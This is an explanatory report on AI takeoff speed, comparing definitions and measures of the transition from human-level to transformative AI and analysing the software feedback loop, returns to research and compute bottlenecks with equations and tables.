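# AI takeoff speed: whether the step from human-level to transformative AI takes about three years or about thirty

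## What takeoff means and how its length is measured

AI takeoff is the period between AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do and AI that has transformed technology and the economy. Some forecasters expect it to last about three years, others expect about thirty, and some expect nothing that could be called a takeoff.

Ajeya Cotra recalled in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) that ten years earlier, people who debated the dangers of AI were asking whether human-level AI was more than a century away or might come within twenty years. By early 2026, even people who doubted those dangers often expected it within five or ten years, or thought it had already come. Cotra suspects that the remaining disagreement is still about timing, but now about what happens after human-level AI arrives. Many people who are not very worried expect human-level AI soon but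 think it will take a very long time to change the physical world.

Takeoff speed affects both the balance of power between countries and the case for slowing AI down. A country with a six-month lead in AI could probably impose its will on everyone else if that lead became centuries in weapons technology, but probably not if it stayed at six months. A delay of a year or two is far more valuable when a century's worth of inventions is about to arrive.

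Part of the gap between the estimates comes from how people define the starting point. Human-level AI is usually called "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, but Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a weaker system. Counting from a weaker system makes takeoff look longer, so two people can agree on the date of every event and still disagree about how long takeoff lasts.

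### Compute, training and copies

Compute is computing power, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. AI developers need it to train models, run experiments and run the finished product. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using huge quantities of data until the model performs well, which can occupy a data centre for months. Running the trained model to answer a question or do a day's work takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training.

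Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of AI capability, and it rises as researchers find better methods. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, multiplies the quality of the methods by the quantity of physical compute and calls the product "effective compute". In Davidson's illustration, one training operation with 2025 methods might achieve as much as ten with 2020 methods. AI can therefore improve a good deal without new chips, and the fastest forecasts depend on this.

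Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so whoever can train a human-level AI can also run a very large workforce of copies almost at once. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that explained Davidson's model to general readers, reproduces a rough calculation. Suppose that training the first human-level AI takes 10³² operations over four months. The chips that did it must perform about 10²⁵ operations a second. If each copy of the finished model needs 10¹⁶ operations a second, a tenth of those chips could run 100 million copies. The inputs are guesses, but the workforce would still be very large even if they were far off.

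### Rival start and end points

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of takeoff in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* as the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual work. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* lists Bostrom's three classes of takeoff: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries). On that scale, the three-year view is moderate and the thirty-year view is slow.

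Behind the classes stood a simple equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter, sets out:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making an AI system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. This effort grows slowly while humans supply it. Once the AI supplies most of it, every gain in intelligence also adds to the effort, and the pace of improvement depends on whether recalcitrance rises faster than the effort does.

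The problem with Bostrom's definition is its end points. Cotra calls both terms slippery and points out that nobody can say how "super" an intelligence is without naming things it can do in the world. Davidson moves both points earlier, starting at AI that could readily automate 20% of intellectual tasks and stopping at 100%, roughly where Bostrom starts. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered two alternative end points: AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas, or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. Decades could separate these two if firms, factories and governments are slow to use what the AI can do, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord put them in one sentence, as if the choice mattered little.

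In the 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining slow takeoff by world output rather than intelligence. Under this definition, a takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. If output grows at a rate of g a year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

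| Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years |
| 3% | 23 years |
| 9% | 8 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

The world economy has lately grown at around 3% a year. Christiano's slow takeoff requires output to double over four years, an average of 19% growth a year, before it doubles in a single year. No one alive has seen four years of such growth. The one-year doubling can immediately follow the four-year doubling, so output can quadruple within five years in a takeoff that still counts as slow.

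AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, checked the historical record for takeoffs that were fast by Christiano's test, meaning periods in which output doubled without having previously doubled within four times as many years. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without an earlier doubling in 4,000 years or less. The same seems true of the period from 10,000 to 4000 BC, when farming began, though the figures for it are sparse. The Industrial Revolution was slow by this test.

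Whether AI would pass the test depends on how quickly its output grows. A reply to the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the whole economy begins when AI produces as much as humans do, because the tripling takes the total from two units to four. Over the preceding four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to match human output, which together with ordinary growth in human output more than doubled the total, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the takeoff is fast, because the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only about an eighth of human output, and the total grew by only roughly a quarter over the preceding four years.

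The original post makes the related objection that AI might improve gradually for years while its share of the economy stays too small to notice, and then quickly come to dominate output. Measuring that takeoff by economic output would make it look shorter than measuring it by AI capabilities.

In February 2026, Cotra proposed a different measure, based on the speed of progress in physical technology. The baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers made discoveries and improved processes over the past twenty years or so, in fields such as computer hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress at that pace these fields would make in each calendar year if, in 2028, AI could do all their intellectual work.

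Cotra sketches three answers. In the fast picture, AI that fully automates AI research improves itself within months until it is unfathomably superhuman, while physical technology barely advances. Then, in months, weeks or even days, it develops technologies that would have taken humans centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft.

In the takeoff that Cotra calls "slow" (her quotation marks), AI also improves AI at an accelerating rate. But this feedback loop requires machines to take over the physical side of producing AI as well, so it accelerates more gradually, and people see physical technology speed up before AI has fully automated science. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

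Cotra says most people who doubt that AI threatens human survival hold the remaining view, in which there is no takeoff. AI scientists speed research up modestly, or just keep it at its old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated. AI helps the richest economies keep growing at 2% a year for a while longer, or perhaps adds half a percentage point to their growth rate.

### Three clocks

These definitions measure takeoff in three different ways. Bostrom and Davidson track AI capability, Cotra tracks physical technology, and Christiano tracks economic output. The three need not advance at the same pace.

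These measures can give very different lengths for the same takeoff. Suppose human-level AI arrives in January 2030 and improves itself into superintelligence by January 2031, so takeoff on the capability clock takes one year. Its designs for new materials, robots and reactors must then wait for experiments, machine tools and construction, and only in 2040 do the technology fields make ten years of progress, at the old rate, per calendar year. Meanwhile, regulators license the results bit by bit, firms reorganise slowly, and much of what people spend money on, such as land and the personal attention of other humans, gets no cheaper. Growth in world output rises slowly from 3% to 30% in 2060. Two forecasters who predicted in 2029 that takeoff would last one year and thirty years would both have been right, the first about capability and the second about economic growth.

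Output statistics can also largely miss enormous differences in technology. Suppose AI makes half of the goods in a fixed basket ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the other half unchanged. The basket now costs 55% of what it did. If the price of the first half falls ten-thousandfold instead, the basket still costs just over 50%. Davidson moved away from growth rates as the main measure for a similar but broader reason, which is that AI capabilities might grow explosively but affect output little or late because of bottlenecks. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to Christiano's test by name. Output's great advantage is that statisticians already measure it, whereas nobody publishes a quarterly figure for years of progress in physical technology.

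Takeoff here means the period from human-level AI to transformative AI. Human-level AI can do about all the intellectual work that human professionals do, at similar or lower cost. Transformative AI has effects on output and technology comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. *Against GDP as a metric* quotes a common way to quantify this from Cotra, who describes software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever that was profitable. The economy now grows about 3% a year, so growth near 30% is a reasonable marker for the end of takeoff. Cotra's measure covers potential effects, but takeoff as defined here ends only when the effects have arrived. An AI that could transform the economy but is still awaiting a license has not ended it.

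Takeoff starts on the capability clock and finishes on the other two. Mixing clocks is a little untidy, but the question of three years or thirty mixes them too. If takeoff ended at superintelligence, the answer would leave out the time it takes to build factories, win permits and persuade hospitals to change their routines, and much of the disagreement is about that time. By this definition, takeoff lasts thirty years in the invented future above.

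### Speed, arrival date and smoothness

People discussing takeoff often conflate three things that can vary separately: how long it lasts, when it starts, and whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps. The confusion is partly due to Christiano's use of "slow takeoff", which came to stand for smooth takeoff but which newcomers took to mean that there would be plenty of time.

*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to calling a smooth takeoff "slow", and its main argument is sound. A smooth takeoff could take less calendar time than one late jump, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, whereas before a late jump developers get little help from AI until near the end. Astral Codex Ten compares smooth progress to the face of Mount Everest, where height changes continuously but the slope is still steep.

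Whether takeoff looks smooth also depends on the measure. According to a note to Cotra's essay in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, a chart of AI's intellectual abilities in the fast picture would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029. People outside the AI companies, who would notice physical technology first, would see very little happen and then a great deal.

The date human-level AI arrives is loosely linked to the speed of takeoff. The same notes in Planned Obsolescence acknowledge that someone who expects a slower takeoff should probably also expect human-level AI later. But a short takeoff can also start late. One reply to the essay on "slow" takeoff gives a hypothetical case in which superintelligence requires a training run of 10³⁴ operations and the first AI able to transform the world requires 3 × 10³³. Both runs are a long way off, but once developers can afford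 the smaller one, they are about a year from the larger one. Another reply recommends replacing adjectives such as "slow" with a start point, an end point and a length of time.

### Whether takeoff has begun

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither gave a definition of AGI or a test for it, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), and no test is generally accepted. Some of the evidence for their claim is strong. Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question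 about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof and that Astra then formalised and checked it.

Researchers who have used the term AGI for decades also disagree about it, mostly over what generality is. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of the term, finds that Astra does nothing he couldn't do unaided, though it works faster. Joscha Bach wants a system that learns far more from far less reading.

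A definition based on professional work is easier to check, and AI in late 2026 does not meet it. Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the research group Epoch AI gave six models eleven realistic tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The graders applied the standards they expect of human work. Hong, Burnham and Bye found in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong's follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), still found none that met the standard for an Epoch employee. Eleven tasks from one small organisation are limited evidence, but unlike most benchmarks, they require a model to gather context and use tools.

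The figure for freelance work is lower but rising faster. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that an AI agent can complete in full. The best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% within eight months of the index's release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed this index and two similar tests and judged the tasks too well defined and self-contained for even high scores to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

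By this report's definition, takeoff had probably not begun by December 2026, though it may be close, and its start will be hard to date even in hindsight. Counting from Brockman's remark and counting from when AI can pass as an Epoch employee could give start dates a year or more apart. That difference could be a third or more of a three-year forecast, but it would hardly affect a thirty-year one.

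## When AI that improves AI speeds itself up

The shortest takeoff forecasts rest on the software feedback loop, in which AI finds better methods for making AI, and the improved AI finds still better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, in a passage that Toby Ord quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

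Good's premises are that AI can do AI research and that better AI does it better. They imply that progress can continue without people, but not that it speeds up, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor designs one 5% better, and the gains keep halving. Each machine is better than the one before it, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

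The argument therefore needs a third premise, that research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. This is the condition from Bostrom's equation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to Good and adds that a shortage of some other input could also stop the explosion.

They also object to assuming that fully automating AI research guarantees acceleration. A company could replace all its researchers with AI, get a one-off jump in pace, and then see progress slow as the easy ideas ran out. Acceleration could also begin while people still do part of the work, provided AI's contribution grows quickly enough. The better test is whether AI progress would keep speeding up if human labour and compute stayed fixed, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

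### The research equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research effort turns into better technology, and several recent models of the software feedback loop start from it. With A for algorithmic efficiency and E for the research effort under way at a given moment, it reads:

dA/dt = θ × E^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of improvement. If it is lower, the speed less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the easy ones run out.

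Jones was modelling human researchers. If β is above zero and the number of researchers is fixed, the growth rate falls over time, so steady progress requires an ever larger workforce. AI changes this because greater efficiency increases research effort. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling its efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to A, so the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λ − β). As A rises, that rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

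The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, or r. When λ is 1, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. If r is below 1, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before it, even with no new chips or people.

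Suppose that AI does all the research, compute is fixed, λ is 1, and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. Each later doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are doing it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. At r = 1.5, the second doubling needs 1.59 times as much research as the first but takes 21% less time. At r = 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 35% longer.

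| Returns to research (r) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.2 months | 2 weeks | 17.5 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 5.4 months | 4.8 years | 18 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. Human researchers, with a growing workforce and supply of chips, achieved nearly that much between 2019 and 2026. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, at predicting text fell 700-fold in that period. At r = 0.7, the AI researchers in the example take more than twice as long as the humans did to make the same gain, even though their first doubling came more than twice as fast.

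The example describes a growing quantity of AI labour. Ord points out that this kind of model describes an efficiency explosion, or labour explosion, and leaves out making each AI researcher more intelligent. Since AI could always choose whichever kind of improvement helped more, Ord regards such models as something of a lower bound.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet been able to measure r for AI research done entirely by AI, so the estimates come from the history of software that people wrote. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports results from 2024. The best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes and record how much playing strength each new version gains. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests, and converted the gains in strength into the extra computing time that would have produced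 them. The resulting r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 can't be excluded. In the ten-doublings example, an r of 0.83 gives a total of just under seven years.

Epoch AI also studied image recognition, reinforcement learning (in which an AI learns by trial and error) and two older kinds of software that solve logic and optimisation problems. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four fields, but the evidence was thin. For each field, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing on the subject, which amounts to a single data point. The image-recognition figures also measure the computing power needed for training, and the reinforcement-learning figures measure how much experience a system needs. Neither set measures the computing power needed to run a finished AI, which determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock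 of chips can run.

Epoch AI puts more weight on the chess result and doesn't see strong evidence that software alone could produce runaway growth. Still, r looks much higher for software than for the average field. For the American economy as a whole, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.32, and Epoch AI got about 0.25 when it repeated the calculation.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson built on these estimates in 2025 to argue that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI had fully automated AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden extended this work by adjusting Epoch AI's image-recognition figure in five ways to fit the case of AI improving AI.

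| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Image recognition: doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Better training methods also make AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run count too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger systems to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

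The first adjustment doubles r because a developer can use a more efficient method to train a more capable AI, which may help research more than running extra copies of the old one. Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of 2 based on estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. The fourth adjustment comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI, looking only at a fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months.

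The final figure depends heavily on these judgement calls. Without the first adjustment it would be below 1, and without the fourth it would be around 2. To account for this uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6 in their simulations. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) reviewed the earlier estimates and found a substantial chance that r is above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. But they consider both the data and the models too weak to settle the question, and recommend targeted experiments instead. The estimates so far put r somewhere near 1, but it could be well above or below that.

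### How much progress fits into a year

Over a short takeoff, the initial pace of AI research can matter as much as whether it then speeds up. Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that compute stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to understand it, check its safety or assess the legal risk.

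The company now has 900 times as much research labour, but its progress doesn't become 900 times as fast, because the AI researchers duplicate some work and share compute for experiments. In a survey, five human AI researchers estimated that such a workforce would make AI progress overall 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to growing compute, so they interpret that mean as a tenfold speed-up of the software half. A version of the Jones equation gives a speed-up of 15 times, which is 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers multiplied by 5.5 from their thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, which they consider conservative. One reason for caution is that weaker AI would already have found the easiest improvements.

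They also set a ceiling on how efficient training can become. They estimate that a human brain learns over a lifetime using about 10²⁴ operations, and they suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10²⁸. Matching the brain would therefore make training about 10,000 times more efficient. Better teaching material and learning methods free of the brain's physical constraints might multiply that gain by between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰. After allowing for uncertainty about the gain from matching the brain, they put the ceiling between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times the starting efficiency. In the simulations, r declines steadily to zero as software approaches this ceiling. With median settings, progress speeds up, then begins to slow after training efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

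Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten. A "year of progress" is the amount that better software and more compute together produced in a recent year. About three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. Another advance of that size, starting from AI that matches top human experts in AI research, would take AI well past people in many fields.

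The 60% figure depends less on r than it may seem to. If software progress jumps to eight times its old pace and stays there, with r at exactly 1, one year brings eight years of software progress, equivalent to four years of progress overall. So three years of overall progress can fit into one without acceleration, as long as the jump doesn't fade too fast. Fitting ten years into one requires software progress to average 20 times its old pace, which takes a much larger initial jump or sustained acceleration. The ceiling must also be far enough away to leave room for it.

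Both acceleration and fizzling are gentler if adding AI researchers speeds up progress less than proportionally. In the ten-doublings example, doubling the number of AI researchers doubled the pace of progress. On Davidson and Houlden's median assumption, it raises the pace by only about 23%. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(0.3 × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, so successive doubling times differ less than in that example. If the first doubling still takes four months, ten doublings, which make AI about a thousand times more efficient, take 30 months instead of 17.5 at r = 1.5. At r = 0.7, where the loop is fizzling out, they take just over five years instead of 18.

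All this assumes that further doublings keep improving AI as much as past ones did. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. It seems reasonable to conclude more broadly, as they do, that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it is now, might be more than 10 times as fast, and could be 30 times as fast only with a fundamentally new approach to AI.

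### Why growth to infinity is hard to reach

At r = 1.5 in the original example, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 19.4 months. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject expects AI to become infinitely capable, since some limit would surely intervene. But the models could still describe events well for a while before that point, so it matters whether they should predict a singularity.

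The prediction depends partly on the form of the Jones equation, which makes the speed of progress proportional to a power of A. Under any such rule, growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. If the speed of progress is instead proportional to A × log A, growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but A remains finite on every date. This could happen if, for example, each AI researcher's output rose slightly with the number of colleagues it could learn from. Ord admits that this intermediate kind of growth would be little more than a curiosity without another reason to expect it.

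The other reason is that each trip round the loop takes time. The equation treats feedback as instant, so any improvement in AI immediately speeds up research. But the next AI can't contribute until its developers, human or otherwise, have designed and trained it. Ord calls the length of one trip the generation time. Suppose it is always three months and each generation squares the efficiency of the last. Starting from 2, efficiency rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 by the end of the first year. This is far faster than exponential growth, but only four generations fit into a year, and efficiency is still finite after any finite number of generations.

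Growth can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many generations fit in before it, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for that to happen. The size of each generation's gain hardly matters, as long as the gains add up without limit. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed in two years, and AI researchers running on them do the work needed for the next doubling. The researchers now think twice as fast, so that doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

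In practice, generation times probably have a minimum length. In Ord's examples, replacing the most advanced way of making chips takes decades, designing a better main training run takes months, and rewriting the software that surrounds a finished model takes seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so their gains would soon run out if the rest stayed the same.

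Ord therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Progress first grows exponentially at a human pace, then faster than exponentially while AI takes over the work and generation times fall. Once generation times can fall no further, progress grows exponentially again, at a much higher rate, and eventually levels off.

This makes the most extreme forecasts less likely but does little to lengthen takeoff, because AI can transform technology without approaching infinity. Ord notes that if AI only made research progress ten times faster than humans would alone, the field would advance by a decade each year, and the shape of the progress curve would stay the same.

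The argument weakens any inference from accelerating progress to nearly unlimited progress soon afterwards. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. A quantity that continued this pattern would never reach a singularity, although under the simpler models the pattern would point to one. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on its entire future course, so measurements over a few months or years can be evidence for or against it, but not proof. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

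The same progress can also look different depending on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on chess's Elo rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A test for acceleration would be of little use if it gave different answers on these two scales.

### Measuring the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues propose a test that largely avoids this problem and also applies while humans still do part of the research. It uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input, and the elasticities along a chain of causes multiply. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds 0.4% to research effort, then 1% more efficiency adds 0.8% to research effort. Multiplying by r gives the efficiency that this effort eventually produces, which closes the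 loop. Acceleration sustains itself if:

r × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1

With an r of 1.2, the product in this example would be 0.96, slightly too low for the loop to speed itself up. In the ten-doublings example, AI did all the research, so effort rose one-for-one with efficiency and the product equaled r.

To apply the test to current AI, Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In the past, doubling the training compute raised a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. For AI progress to speed itself up, each point would then have to raise research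 productivity by more than about 15%.

Doubling efficiency adds four and a half points. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, those points roughly double research effort, which is just enough to double efficiency again when r is 1. One point is the gap between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

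Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which puts the product at about 0.56. On these numbers, AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration.

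The 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains. Research as a whole also speeds up less than the tasks people do, because labour is only one of its inputs. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Even a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

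But the threshold may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues list, but do not use, a recent estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year when all the methods that go into a model are counted. If that is right and research effort has still been tripling each year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The loop would then exceed the threshold at 9%, though not at 4%. The finding that the loop is currently too weak is therefore less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests.

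The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the return had risen evenly from zero over the 16 points, its latest value would be about 17%, already past the threshold. Nobody knows whether it did, but an average over a year or more could stay below the threshold even after the return had passed it.

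Company spending is another reason to expect a rise. Under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, the return per point equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number for how much better AI is worth relative to more copies of it. They estimate that number at between 0.15 and 0.3, though they consider these estimates out of date. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. No company publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on salaries and experiments. But it is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

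Even if the product passes 1, it may not stay there, because shortages of compute or data, or uneven progress within AI research, could weaken the loop. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute to almost nothing would still only double overall efficiency. Similarly, if a program uses a chip at half its full capacity, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of its own development where results are easy to check, and progress then slows when the remaining parts hold it back. But better AI also brings in money for more chips and data, which adds another loop that could push the total past 1 even if software alone fell short.

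The software loop also requires only abilities useful for AI research. AI could improve faster and faster at programming, mathematics and optimisation while improving only slowly at work where success is hard to check or good training data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could begin before AI reaches human level across the professions, and so before takeoff starts, and it could continue for some time with little effect on economic output. The acceleration might also broaden suddenly if, for instance, an AI built to score well on benchmarks discovered a way to learn new kinds of work from very few examples.

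## What could hold the software loop back

The estimates of acceleration mostly assume that AI research needs only thinking, which more or better AI researchers can supply. But research also uses compute, calendar time and data, and it may run out of easy improvements. Any of these could slow the software feedback loop even if returns to research, r, are above 1. A delay of a few months would hardly change the length of takeoff, but a lasting limit could tie AI progress to how fast companies build chip factories or how fast AI gains experience in hospitals and law firms.

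### Experiments need compute

AI researchers can seldom tell by thinking alone whether an idea will work. They usually have to compare a model trained with the new method to one trained without it. In the software loop, the number of researchers multiplies while the stock of chips for these experiments stays the same. How much the extra researchers add then depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments.

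Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, a plentiful input can largely replace a scarce one, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits total output. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers.

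Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine researchers (L) and research compute (K) into research effort (F) with a standard formula:

F = [γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). Suppose researchers and compute have equal weight and start at one unit each. If compute stays fixed, adding researchers multiplies research effort as follows.

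| σ | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times the researchers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu put this research effort into the Jones equation and assume that AI can perfectly replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, the loop accelerates only if r exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if new ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

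Still, a σ below 1 doesn't rule out a short takeoff. In the table, research effort can only double at a σ of 0.5, but it can rise 16-fold at 0.8, which could fit several years of progress into one.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From this pattern they estimated a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

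But useful experiments may have to be close in size to the most advanced models, which have grown enormously. When Whitfill and Wu count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the price of an experiment rises faster than salaries, and they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless the number of experiments also increases.

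The same data give opposite answers, and neither is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate drops to 0.89 in a robustness test that calculates the price of compute differently. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their robustness tests qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold between the two answers.

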